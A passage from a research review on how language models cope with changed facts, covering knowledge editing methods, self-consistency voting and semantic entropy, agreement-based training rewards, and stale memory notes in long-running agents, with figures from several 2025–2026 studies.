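Anand also tested whether the loss matters when a model answers questions from search results. For each question, the search returned a correct document, an outdated one and one designed to mislead. Every version of the model received the same documents, so differences in accuracy had to come from the model. The unedited model scored 0.592, compared with 0.471 after gentle LoRA and 0.454 after MEMIT.

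Real searches don't always return two misleading documents for each correct one, so the drop in ordinary use could be smaller. The log-odds scores correctly predicted which versions of the model would do worse with these documents. They were less useful for predicting which individual answers would fail, with an AUROC of 0.701 after gentle LoRA and 0.513, about the same as guessing, after MEMIT. A developer could use the scores to decide whether to release an edited model, but a user couldn't rely on them to tell which answers to distrust.

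Anand, the study's only author, tested two models, each with 7 billion parameters. The main result for gentle LoRA on Qwen comes from one ordering of the edits. On a Mistral model, three orderings of the same 1,000 edits raised the area by 0.047, 0.090 and 0.149. All three are well above the results for matching noise, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

Some methods did much more general damage. With mostly standard settings, three of the five combinations of model and method fell to about the level of guessing on MMLU, even though the edits still passed the usual success test. The damage also depended on the order of the edits. AlphaEdit left Qwen with MMLU scores of 0.275 and 0.245 in two orderings, but 0.518 in a third, so testing one sequence of edits doesn't show that another will be safe.

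### Attempts to repair editing

One way to update related facts is to use logical rules to work out an edit's consequences, then edit those too. Cohen and colleagues wrote such rules for 54 relations, but used them to create test questions rather than to repair models. The extra edits could worsen the other side effects. If 100 updates each have nine consequences, the model needs 1,000 edits, the number that did so much harm in Anand's tests.

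Zhong and colleagues' method, MeLLo, stores new facts in a separate list instead of changing the model's weights. The model splits a question into steps, answers each from memory and checks each answer against the most relevant fact on the list. With all 1,868 test cases based on real changes loaded together, GPT-J answered 30.7% of the combined questions correctly with MeLLo, compared with 4.6% using MEND. GPT-3.5, a more capable model, reached 85.5% with MeLLo. MeLLo largely fixes the problem of related facts for a capable model, as long as the model finds the right entry and uses it instead of its remembered answer.

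Another approach limits how much an edit changes the probabilities of other words. *KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) stops raising the probability of the new answer once it reaches a chosen threshold, 85% in the main tests, and preserves the relative probabilities of the other words. Suppose a model gives the new answer "Shapiro" 1%, "Wolf" 60%, the earlier governor "Corbett" 30% and everything else 9%. An ideal edit would raise "Shapiro" to 85% and divide the remaining 15% among the others in their original proportions, leaving about 9.1% for "Wolf" and 4.5% for "Corbett".

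After 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, KLOD's locality score, the share of predictions about unrelated facts that stayed the same, was 44.75%, compared with 1.87% for a strong fine-tuning method. Its paraphrase score was lower, at 47.37% to 55.83%. On Qwen, KLOD beat the fine-tuning method on both measures. KLOD therefore greatly reduces the damage to unrelated facts, but on Llama it still changed more than half of those predictions.

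KLOD's threshold is a setting, so it doesn't measure how likely a new fact is to be true or to stay true. The main tests of KLOD measure edit success, locality and general ability, so they don't show whether it would prevent the loss of judgement that Anand found.

*One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* (Qiu, Hakso and colleagues, 2026) introduces SoftEdit, which more directly adjusts a model's confidence on questions with several plausible answers. If 70% of doctors suggest one diagnosis and 30% another, SoftEdit trains the model to give the two diagnoses with those probabilities. It stores each weight change separately and applies it only when a new question is close enough to the edited one, so unrelated questions use the original weights.

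Qiu and colleagues report that SoftEdit produces better calibration than existing editors on two large datasets, including on similar questions that weren't part of the edit. SoftEdit might therefore help with disputed claims, where ordinary editing would force the model toward one answer. But the method matches the answers people give, which can be wrong. The right probabilities can also change with new evidence, so someone would still have to update the edit.

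## Do methods that reward agreement penalize a correct update?

SoftEdit adjusts a model to match the answers that people give. Many other methods use no outside answers and treat agreement among a model's own answers as a sign of truth. These methods can penalize a correct update, because the update competes with the answer the model originally learned. The amount of harm depends on whether the update is outside the model, in the prompt or in the weights.

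### How the methods work

Besides measuring confidence, self-consistency can choose an answer by majority vote. On a reasoning problem, only the final answers $y_1, \ldots, y_N$ count, and the most frequent one wins:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[y_i = y].$$

Voting over 40 samples raised the accuracy of PaLM, an older Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4% on a set of school mathematics problems, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

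Voting works when a model's mistakes are spread over many different answers. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and no wrong answer more than 10% of the time, the right answer wins with enough samples, even though most samples are wrong. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) describes voting as a way to estimate the model's distribution of answers. Extra samples therefore make the vote more likely to pick the model's most likely answer, whether or not that answer is true.

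SelfCheckGPT, a method from 2023, looks for fabrications in longer text. It draws $N$ more responses to the same prompt and compares each sentence of the original answer with all of them. In one version, a separate model estimates the probability that a response $s_n$ contradicts the sentence $r$, and the score is the average:

$$S(r) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} P(\text{contradiction} \mid r, s_n).$$

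The idea is that a model tends to repeat facts it has learned, while invented details vary from one response to the next. A high score therefore suggests a fabrication.

Semantic entropy, described earlier, depends on how the answers are grouped by meaning. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), two answers belonged to the same group if each implied the other. If group $c$ has a share $p_c$ of the probability, the semantic entropy is

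$$SE = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c.$$

For example, in *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), five samples on a multiple-choice question were D, A, B, D and C. The answers had shares of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, which gives an entropy of 1.92 bits. This was above the threshold of 1.34 bits, so the system passed the question to a larger model, which answered it correctly. Five identical answers would have given an entropy of zero, even if they were all wrong.

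*The Confidence Manifold* also tested semantic entropy on questions about common misconceptions. Wrong answers had higher average entropy than right ones, 0.115 compared with 0.060, but entropy separated the two with an AUROC of only 0.58. The models had learned the misconceptions and repeated them confidently. Outdated answers are similar in that plenty of training text supports them.

There seems to be no published test of majority voting on facts that changed after a model's training. Three conclusions are therefore inferences from how the methods work: voting preserves outdated answers, voting amplifies the likelier side of a knowledge conflict, and SelfCheckGPT can flag correct updates. Researchers have tested semantic entropy on changed facts, and agreement in models that have learned new facts.

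### When only the world has changed

Suppose that when someone asks who governs Pennsylvania, a model answers "Tom Wolf" in 90% of samples, "Josh Shapiro" in 2% and other names in the rest. These percentages stay the same when Shapiro takes office. A vote over 15 samples returns Wolf almost every time, with about 90% agreement. If every different name counts as a contradiction, SelfCheckGPT gives a sentence naming Wolf an inconsistency score of about 0.10 and a sentence naming Shapiro about 0.98. Both methods favour the outdated answer, and drawing more samples only gives a more precise estimate of how often the model answers "Tom Wolf".

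This fits the finding by Elbadry and colleagues that semantic entropy barely distinguishes changed facts from unchanged ones. They also tested CCS, which searches a model's activations for a direction that gives a statement and its negation consistent probabilities, and it did no better, with an average AUROC of 0.54. They tested detection rather than voting, but a vote uses the same distribution of answers that semantic entropy summarizes.

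A model can also repeat an error in every sample. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew 15 samples in addition to a model's default answer and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers were wrong and meant the same thing. Such an error has a semantic entropy of zero, the lowest possible value. A correct answer can at best tie with it, so the AUROC for detecting these errors can't exceed 0.5 if the same samples are used to identify the errors and compute the entropy. In the tests, the AUROC ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied between samples.

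Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. The questions covered science and trivia with fixed answers, so these errors weren't outdated facts, but a model could repeat a former governor's name just as consistently.

### When the update is in the prompt

A user or a search tool can put the update in the prompt, where it competes with the model's memory. Let $p$ be the chance that a single sample gives the new answer, and suppose that all other samples give the old one. With an odd number of samples $N$, the new answer wins the vote with probability

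$$P(\text{new answer wins}) = \sum_{k=(N+1)/2}^{N} \binom{N}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{N-k}.$$

| Chance of the new answer per sample | 5 samples | 15 samples | 51 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16% | 5% | under 1% |
| 40% | 32% | 21% | 7% |
| 60% | 68% | 79% | 93% |
| 70% | 84% | 95% | over 99% |

Majority voting penalizes a correct update that the model accepts in less than half of its samples and helps one that it accepts in more than half. If the model accepts an update in 40% of samples, a user who asks once gets the new answer 40% of the time, but a majority vote over 15 samples returns it only 21% of the time. If a test has an acceptance rate of 40% on half its questions and 60% on the other half, average accuracy is 50% with or without voting, so the average would not show the effect.

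The threshold is lower when the old answers are divided. If the new answer has a 40% chance and two former governors have 30% each, the new answer wins with enough samples. The new answer can also lose votes if the program doesn't count "Shapiro" and "Governor Josh Shapiro" as the same answer.

It's hard to say which side of the threshold real updates fall on. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) describes a 2021 study in which models kept their remembered answer 47% of the time when the researchers swapped a name in the passage, and a 2024 study in which models followed fluently written counterevidence 96% of the time. These rates are averages over many questions, so they don't give the per-question probabilities the formula needs. If a model has a 53% chance of following the passage on every question, voting over 15 samples raises this to about 59%. If it always follows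 the passage on 53% of questions and never on the others, voting changes nothing.

Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, tested 34 models on 200 radiology questions and tried voting on some of them, usually with 20 samples. Voting changed the results by at most one percentage point in each condition, while adding a clinician's short explanation to the prompt raised average accuracy from 73.5% to 94.1%. One condition added a distracting or partly conflicting sentence to the explanation, but the right answer stayed the same, so the experiment doesn't show how voting affects a correct update.

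The study also found more agreement on wrong answers after a search. When the prompt included reports from a multi-step search, a confidence score based on agreement averaged 90.6% for wrong answers, up from 86.8% without documents. The models got different questions wrong in the two conditions, which may explain part of the rise. Still, documents can make a model's answers more uniform without making all of them right.

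The same calculation applies in reverse when the model knows the current answer but the prompt contains an outdated document, as in the tests by Ahmed and colleagues. If 60% of single answers follow the outdated document, a majority vote over 15 samples will follow it 79% of the time.

### Checking a retrieved answer against memory

A system can use a document to write its answer but leave the document out when it draws samples to check that answer. This could happen if a developer adds SelfCheckGPT to a search tool and the check reuses only the user's question. The samples then come from the model's memory alone.

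With the Pennsylvania numbers, the retrieved answer "Shapiro" gets a contradiction score of about 0.98, an invented name that the model never produces gets 1.00, and the outdated answer "Wolf" gets 0.10. A filter that blocks every sentence scoring above 0.5 would block both the correct update and the fabrication but let the outdated answer through. Moving the threshold wouldn't help much, because the update and the fabrication have almost the same score.

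Including the document in the samples removes this problem, but the model will probably repeat the document in most samples, so a claim from a false document will also pass. Drawing both sets of samples and comparing them would be more useful. If the model names Wolf without the document and Shapiro with it, there is a knowledge conflict, and the system can look for a second source or check the document's date. The comparison can't show which answer is right, but it prevents the system from treating a conflict as evidence of fabrication.

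### When the update is in the weights

Further training can put an update into the model's weights, which should change how often the model gives each answer. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge*, tested whether confidence follows such changes. A method has persistent calibration if its confidence stays accurate as the model's knowledge changes, without new labelled examples for each version. They compared checkpoints (versions saved during training) of Marin 8B and two sizes of Olmo 3. The correct answers to the trivia questions stayed the same throughout, so only the models' knowledge changed.

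An ordinary test can't show whether confidence depends on a model's knowledge or on the difficulty of the question. Nearly every checkpoint can name the capital of France, but few can name an obscure opera singer, so a method can do well by giving high confidence to easy questions. The researchers therefore built a contrast set for each pair of checkpoints, containing only the questions that one answered correctly and the other incorrectly. A method that gives both checkpoints the same confidence on each question can't beat chance on this set.

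Selecting questions this way distorts calibration. Suppose two checkpoints are each right 80% of the time, independently of each other, and always state 80% confidence. Each is right on only half of the contrast set, because every question there has exactly one right answer between them. Wang and colleagues correct for this by changing the confidences $p_1$ and $p_2$ to

$$p_1' = \frac{p_1(1-p_2)}{p_1(1-p_2) + p_2(1-p_1)}, \qquad p_2' = 1 - p_1'.$$

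The numerator is the probability that checkpoint 1 is right and checkpoint 2 is wrong, and the denominator is the probability that exactly one of them is right. Two confidences of 80% become 50% each, while 90% and 60% become about 86% and 14%. The formula treats the two outcomes as independent, which isn't generally true for two versions of one model. But a correction the researchers fitted to the data gave similar results.

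To measure self-consistency, the researchers searched for ten likely answers, grouped those with the same meaning and used the total probability of the top group as the confidence. This approximates the agreement among many random samples. They compared this with an "oracle", a version of the model fine-tuned on labelled answers from the same checkpoints as the test to state its confidence. The table shows AUROC on *Jeopardy!* quiz show questions. The last column is for a simple rule that always gives later checkpoints more confidence.

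| Model | Self-consistency, all questions | Oracle, all questions | Self-consistency, contrast sets | Oracle, contrast sets | Later-is-better rule, contrast sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.873 | 0.888 | 0.741 | 0.855 | 0.633 |
| Marin 8B | 0.886 | 0.890 | 0.760 | 0.825 | 0.735 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.893 | 0.894 | 0.754 | 0.840 | 0.653 |

On Marin 8B, self-consistency almost matched the oracle across all questions but was clearly worse on the contrast sets. It beat the simple rule only slightly, so much of its score could come from later checkpoints being right more often.

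A different measure removes this advantage by weighting answers the model gained and answers it lost equally. On this measure, the Marin checkpoint with the right answer had higher self-consistency in about 67% of cases, counting ties as half. The oracle reached 73%, and the simple rule performed at chance.

Wang and colleagues ran two controls to see how much of the result an earlier checkpoint could explain. The "copy" control reused the earlier checkpoint's confidence in its own answers. On TriviaQA, another set of trivia questions, this control scored 0.83 to 0.85 on all questions but exactly 0.5 on the contrast sets. The "surrogate" control had the earlier checkpoint rate the later checkpoints' answers. It scored 0.695 on Marin's contrast sets, compared with 0.823 for self-consistency.

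Self-consistency also had a higher AUROC than the surrogate for both Olmo models. The surrogate scored slightly higher only on Marin's balanced measure, at 0.277 compared with 0.263 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. So agreement partly follows new knowledge, because as a model learns a fact, it tends to give the right answer more probability, and its samples agree more.

None of these questions required a new answer to replace one that had once been true. If further training raises "Shapiro" from 2% to 40% but leaves "Wolf" at 55%, the vote still returns Wolf, though the lower agreement is now some warning that the answer may be wrong. Edited models also tend to be underconfident, so knowledge editing can leave agreement on a new fact lower than the model's accuracy justifies.

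Confidence training transferred better from early checkpoints to later ones than the other way round. For Olmo 3 7B on TriviaQA, a confidence method trained on a checkpoint a tenth of the way through the model's training had an AUROC of 0.870 on the finished model. A method trained on the finished model itself had 0.885 there, but only 0.671 on the early checkpoint. Training on several checkpoints also improved confidence transfer for Marin, raising AUROC on later contrast sets from 0.642 to 0.806.

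A separate verifier's knowledge can fall behind that of the model it checks. The researchers tested a verifier built on Qwen3-8B that saw only the question and the proposed answer. It matched the oracle on Olmo 3 7B, apparently because it knew many of the answers. It did worse than the oracle on Marin 8B and Olmo 3 32B, where it knew fewer of the answers in the contrast sets. A fixed verifier will therefore probably become less useful as the model it checks learns new facts.

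### When errors concentrate on one answer

Voting works less well when wrong answers coincide. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured this with the probability that two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same problem are identical:

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of wrong answers, and $n_a$ is how many of them are $a$. If four of six wrong answers are "12" and two are "15", then $C = (12+2)/30 \approx 0.47$.

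Althoubi used Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without written reasoning using the same weights. Turning reasoning on raised $C$ in all ten comparisons across two model sizes and five question sets. For the larger model, $C$ rose from 0.609 to 0.744 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It also rose in all nine usable comparisons limited to problems on which both modes made at least two errors.

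Reasoning also made errors rarer, so it didn't make voting worse overall. With reasoning, the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. On the main set of mathematics problems, voting closed about a quarter of the gap to perfect accuracy with or without reasoning.

Reasoning may not help as much with outdated facts. It can lead a model to the right sum, but it can't reveal who won an election held after the training data ended. It could help the model work out that Wolf's second term must be over, which would make "Wolf" a less likely answer without showing who replaced him.

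Voting can also lower the chance of a right answer on most questions while raising average accuracy. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples for each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions. Compared with a single sample, voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama 3 8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because a few questions improved a great deal. The voting formula predicts this pattern when a wrong answer is often the most likely one. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) also describes earlier work in which accuracy rose and then fell as the number of votes grew.

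High agreement among samples didn't show when the majority answer could be trusted. On the questions with the most agreement, Qwen's majority answer was right 52.5% of the time and Llama's only 28.6%. Token probability didn't help choose between samples either. A Qwen sample that disagreed with the majority typically gave its own answer hundreds of millions of times the probability of the next option, because its reasoning had already reached that answer.

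A larger model's samples can agree more without its answers being more accurate. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, GPT-4.1's samples agreed more on GPQA Diamond than those of the smaller GPT-4.1 mini (89% compared with 82%), but GPT-4.1's majority answer was right slightly less often (48% compared with 52%).

In a long answer, one false claim can also make later false claims more consistent. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) found that semantic entropy was about 30% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first false claim in a run. If an answer begins by naming a former governor as the current one, later claims about that governor's current policies might look more reliable for the same reason, though the study didn't test outdated facts.

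### Can better voting fix the problem?

Althoubi tested seven ways of giving confident samples more weight, on eight models and five sets of questions, and none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain vote. The weighted and plain votes gave the same answer 98.5% of the time. An outdated answer would probably be even harder to correct by weighting, because the model can be more confident in it than in the update.

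Another remedy tests whether an answer survives when the model repeats part of its reasoning. Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, cut each chain of reasoning three quarters of the way through, had the model finish it again and gave more weight to answers that reappeared. Let $r_C$ be the chance that a correct answer reappears and $r_W$ the chance that a wrong one does. With two possible answers and enough samples, the correct one wins if its share of the original samples is greater than

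$$\frac{r_W}{r_C + r_W}.$$

On science olympiad questions, correct answers from GPT-OSS-120B reappeared 66.0% of the time and wrong ones 22.3%. At these rates, a correct answer would need only about 25% of the original samples to win, instead of the 50% it would need in a plain vote.

But the method helps only if correct answers reappear more often than wrong ones. For a changed fact, the old answer could easily be the more stable one. If it reappears 90% of the time and the new one 60%, the new answer needs $0.9/(0.6+0.9) = 60\%$ of the vote to win, so the method would penalize the update more than plain voting does. Iwase and colleagues tested only mathematics and science problems, so it's unknown whether the old or the new answer is usually more stable when a fact has changed.

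Some methods make use of minority answers. *Mirror-Consistency* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) had the model compare each dissenting answer with the majority and write a list of things to check in later samples. With GPT-3.5 on school mathematics, this raised accuracy from 85.4% to 86.7% and roughly halved the calibration error, from 0.081 to 0.039. But the method can only use a dissenting answer that appears in the samples. If the model names Shapiro in 2% of samples, the chance that at least one of ten samples will name him is only 18%.

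*When to Vote, When to Rewrite* (2026) has a similar limitation. It uses majority voting when samples disagree slightly and rewrites the question when they disagree strongly. If the samples all give the same outdated answer, neither step applies.

A second model can catch some errors that the first one repeats. In tests by Tan and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error in only 9.6% of the cases where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. The researchers also trained a classifier on the internal activations of both models, which improved detection in every test. With a classifier trained on a different set of questions, the AUROC for detecting Llama 3.1 8B's self-consistent errors on science questions rose from 0.729 to 0.829.

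This advantage may be smaller for outdated facts. Two models with similar cutoffs have probably both learned that Wolf is governor, so their agreement adds little evidence that he still is. A model with a later cutoff would be more useful, because its disagreement could point to a change. Even on questions whose answers don't change, adding models doesn't always help. In the radiology study, all three models in a group chose the same wrong answer on about 6% of questions, and voting among them was on average less accurate than using the best one alone.

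Results from outside the model seem to be the most promising remedy. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, tested three models on 150 competition mathematics questions, with 16 votes per question. When the majority vote was wrong, the right answer appeared among the samples only 43% of the time, so even a perfect method of choosing between samples could not have corrected most of these errors.

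Having the same model reason again rarely changed the vote. A better method was to have the model write and run eight programs, then replace the majority answer if at least six of them agreed on a different one. This corrected 2.6 errors per 100 questions and introduced none. Finding out who governs Pennsylvania would take a search, though, because a program can't determine that without a current source.

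*SAGE* (2025) compares voting with search for judging whether answers are correct. GPT-4o did only modestly better when it voted over ten verdicts from memory than when it gave a single verdict. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, a vote among three different models scored 0.609 on one set of questions, a single web search scored 0.658, and repeated searching scored 0.914. In one example, a search for perfect games in Major League Baseball after 2012 showed that a proposed answer was outdated.

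### Agreement as a training reward

Developers can also use agreement to train a model when they have no correct answers to compare with. A program samples several answers, treats the majority answer as correct and rewards the samples that match it. Unlike voting, this training changes the model's weights, so it affects later answers too. We can work out from the reward how it affects updated answers, but there seems to be no experiment that measures the effect on changed facts.

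Suppose a sample earns a reward of 1 if it matches another sample from the same model and 0 if it doesn't. If the model gives the new answer with probability $p$ and the old one otherwise, the average reward is

$$R(p) = p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

At $p = 0.4$, the reward is 0.52. It rises to 1 if the model always gives the same answer, whether old or new, so the reward doesn't depend on which answer is true. But training moves in small steps, and from $p = 0.4$ a small step toward the old answer raises the reward, while a small step toward the new one lowers it.

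An update could disappear within a few rounds of training. Suppose each round doubles the odds of the likelier answer. A new answer that starts at 40% falls to 25%, 14% and then 8%, while one that starts at 60% rises to 75%, 86% and then 92%. Like voting, training favors whichever answer was ahead at the start, but its effect on the model lasts.

This would also make the error harder to detect. The old answer's share rises from 60% to 92%, so a system that searches only when samples disagree might have searched before the training but not afterwards. On a benchmark with an outdated answer key, accuracy would appear to improve.

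If the prompts used for training include documents, the effect could spread beyond individual facts. Training rewards the model for ignoring documents when answers from memory win most votes, and for following documents, including false ones, when answers based on them win. The model could learn either habit without getting better at judging which source is right.

Rewarding only answers that match a current source would instead favor the new answer. If each round doubled the odds of that answer, an update that started at 40% would rise to 57%, 73% and then 84%. The developer would still have to keep the source up to date, because rewarding matches with an outdated source would train the model to repeat outdated answers.

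## How should an agent that runs for months treat what it stored earlier?

An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop to use tools and work through a task in many steps. An agent that works for months has to keep more information than fits in one prompt, so it writes notes that the software can look up later. Claims in both its weights and its notes can go out of date.

Everything in an agent's weights comes from before the training cutoff, while each of its notes has its own date. When a developer replaces the model with a newer one, the notes don't change, so a model trained on text that names Josh Shapiro as governor of Pennsylvania may still find a note from its predecessor naming Tom Wolf. Correcting a note is much easier than editing a fact into the weights, but somebody has to notice that the note is wrong.

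### How an outdated claim comes back as evidence

Suppose an agent uses a model whose training data end in September 2022, when Wolf was governor. The agent starts work in September 2024.

1. In September, it makes a contact list for a letter campaign. It fills in "Governor of Pennsylvania: Tom Wolf" from its weights and saves the list without recording where the name came from.
2. In October, another task needs the governor's name. The software finds the note and adds it to the prompt, where it agrees with the model's parametric knowledge.
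3. The agent treats this agreement as confirmation, skips the search and sends a letter to Wolf.
4. It summarizes its work in a new note dated October 2024, which lists Wolf as the governor it contacted.
5. In November, a search finds an article from January 2023 about Shapiro taking office. The note is almost two years newer than the article, so a rule that prefers the newest source keeps Wolf.

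In step 3, the agent counts one source twice. The survival formula gave the remembered name a 58% chance of being right two years after the cutoff. The note adds no evidence, just as a copied news report wouldn't, so the chance stays at 58%. If the agent mistakes the note for an independent report with a likelihood ratio of 10, it raises its estimate to 93%. That is above the 90% at which a search stopped being worthwhile in the earlier example.

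The error in step 5 comes from the note's date, which shows when the agent wrote the note, not when anyone last checked the fact. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) studied how much a misleading date matters. They tested Qwen3 models of four sizes on tasks such as booking a meeting room. The prompt contained the correct room from an authoritative calendar and an old note with a different room. In some versions, they made the old note look more current than the calendar.

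| Model size (parameters) | Followed a plain old note | Followed an old note made to look current |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 19% | 63% |
| 1.7 billion | 0% | 72% |
| 4 billion | 0% | 93% |
| 8 billion | 0% | 100% |

The larger models ignored the plain note but nearly always followed the disguised one. When each feature was tested separately, a newer date made the largest model follow the note 56 percentage points more often and the smallest 26 points more often. A date one day newer than the calendar entry was enough. The larger models also read dates more accurately, which may be why a wrong date misled them more.

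These models are small, and each test covered a single decision with a fixed prompt. The results show that step 5 can happen, but not how often a real agent goes through the whole loop.

### Noticing that a note has expired

In the governor example, a web page eventually contradicts the note, but often nothing contradicts a note so openly. Suppose a user tells an assistant that they enjoy cycling to work every day. Months later, they say they broke their leg playing basketball and ask how to recover. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but if the user asks for a commute plan that week, the assistant shouldn't suggest the bike.

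*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 400 such scenarios on more than 100 everyday topics. In a direct conflict, both messages concern the same fact. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In a propagated conflict, a change in one thing undermines a belief about another, as the broken leg undermines the belief about the commute. Language models wrote the scenarios, and human experts reviewed and edited them. The researchers then hid the two key conversations among unrelated ones, in histories of up to 150,000 tokens.

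Each scenario has three questions, for a total of 1,200. One asks directly whether the old belief still holds, such as whether the user still cycles to work. Another assumes it does, for example by asking for a bike maintenance plan because the user rides every day. The last asks for something that depends on the change, such as a commute plan, without mentioning the bike or the leg. Each cell in the table shows the share of suitable answers for direct conflicts, then for propagated ones.

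| System | Notices the change | Resists the false premise | Acts on the new state | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% / 69.0% | 30.0% / 14.0% | 71.0% / 55.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0% / 42.0% | 4.0% / 3.5% | 39.0% / 23.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0% / 9.0% | 2.0% / 2.0% | 29.0% / 17.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.0% / 9.5% | 0% / 0% | 11.0% / 1.5% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem, a memory system | 52.5% / 21.5% | 1.0% / 0.5% | 23.5% / 7.5% | 17.8% |
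| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM, the researchers' prototype | 91.0% / 89.0% | 78.0% / 75.0% | 32.0% / 43.0% | 68.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest among the models without a memory system, at 55.2%. It usually noticed a direct change when asked about it, but accepted most questions that assumed the old state. The other models accepted nearly all such questions. The newest models in the test date from early 2026, so later ones may do better.

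The false-premise test is somewhat ambiguous because the question is also the most recent message. Its premise that the user rides every day could mean that the leg has healed. The benchmark accepts only answers that reject the premise, but asking the user about the leg may be the best reply. Still, a model that writes the maintenance plan without mentioning the injury has ignored something relevant.

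The memory systems often had the new information but didn't use it. LightMem retrieved it for 77.5% of the false-premise questions but still answered 99% of those questions incorrectly. The problem began when the system stored the new information. It found the matching old note in 60.5% of cases but marked only 3.3% of those notes as needing an update.

CUPMEM checks old notes whenever a new conversation arrives. A language model looks for notes that the new information could affect, including notes on related subjects, and keeps each one, replaces it, or marks it as stale or uncertain. When the system later answers a question, it treats only active notes as current facts. This raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the gain came from noticing changes and resisting false premises. CUPMEM was worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro at acting on the new state, so correctly marking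 a note doesn't guarantee that the model will use it in a plan.

If a user who cycles breaks a leg, the agent's stored note about cycling is out of date only until the leg heals. An agent that permanently marks the note as stale will give bad advice six months later, so the note needs a date for rechecking.

### When the old and new versions sit side by side

Even when the store contains an explicit update, a model can still answer from the old version. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, isolated this problem by always including the newest fact in the prompt. They gave two Qwen models four numbered notes and told them that higher numbers replace lower ones. When the other three notes were unrelated, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. Replacing one unrelated note with the old version of the fact cut accuracy to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and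 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. In all 50 errors across both models, the model chose the old version.

The updates were invented and often contradicted common knowledge. One note credited *The Marriage of Figaro* to Pierre Beaumarchais, and a later one credited it to Thomas Kyd. The old note therefore often agreed with the model's weights, so the test can't show how much of the harm comes from the note itself. But the weights and the old note also agree in the governor example, where both favor Wolf.

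In a related test with Qwen2.5-7B, retrieving more notes made the answers worse. Accuracy fell from 45% to 32% as the space for notes grew from 64 to 512 tokens, although the notes always included the newest fact.

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) studied which versions of a fact reach the prompt, using 892 facts from TempLAMA that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as athletes' teams and office-holders. If an agent has stored two of the cyclist Peter Sagan's teams, both notes match the question "Which team does Sagan play for now?" about equally well. A standard search for similar text ranked an outdated version first for 53% of the 468 test questions.

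The table compares three ways of handling old versions. The answers come from Qwen2.5-14B, which received the top five search results.

| Method | Current version ranked first | Right answers, no dates shown | Right answers, dates shown | Notes stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything, rank by similarity | 46.4% | 55.8% | 95.9% | 995 |
| Keep everything, put the newer of the top two first | 92.5% | 32.9% | 95.7% | 995 |
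| Overwrite the old version | 97.2% | 97.9% | 97.9% | 467 |

Putting the newer note first doubled the share of searches that ranked the current version first, but it made the model's answers worse. The old version was still in the prompt, and the model couldn't identify the current one. A second model, GLM-4.6, improved only from 61.1% to 67.7%. Showing the year next to each note largely solved the problem for both models and added almost no overhead.

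Murshed also compared two methods that returned the same first result for every question. One overwrote old versions, while the other kept them lower in the results. Without dates, Qwen was right 98.3% of the time with the first method and 32.7% with the second. The old versions must have caused the difference, since nothing else in the results differed systematically.

The two studies' results seem to conflict on whether marking the order of notes is enough. Qwen2.5-14B was almost always right when the notes were labeled with years, but Qwen2.5-7B was wrong more than half the time even with numbered notes and an explicit rule. Qwen2.5-7B is smaller, and its updates contradicted what it had learned in training, whereas the StaleBench updates were real. Dates may therefore help least when the model's weights strongly support the old version.

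Overwriting avoids this conflict, but the system has to recognize that two notes describe the same fact. When later notes used short names, such as "Ebrard" for the politician Marcelo Ebrard, a method that needed the full name ranked the current version first only 16.9% of the time, down from 97.2%. Matching names more loosely in both the notes and the question raised this to 83.1%. Overwriting also destroys the history, which is a serious loss if someone later asks what the agent knew when it made a decision.

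Existing memory products can also record updates without using them in retrieval. Graphiti marked 157 of 179 replaced facts as no longer valid, but its default search did not use these marks. Ranking valid facts first raised the share of correct answers from 59.3% to 89.3%.

Agents that can use tools don't reliably act on current notes either. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the search found the latest value in 55 of the hard test episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of those.

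### Notes that depend on other notes

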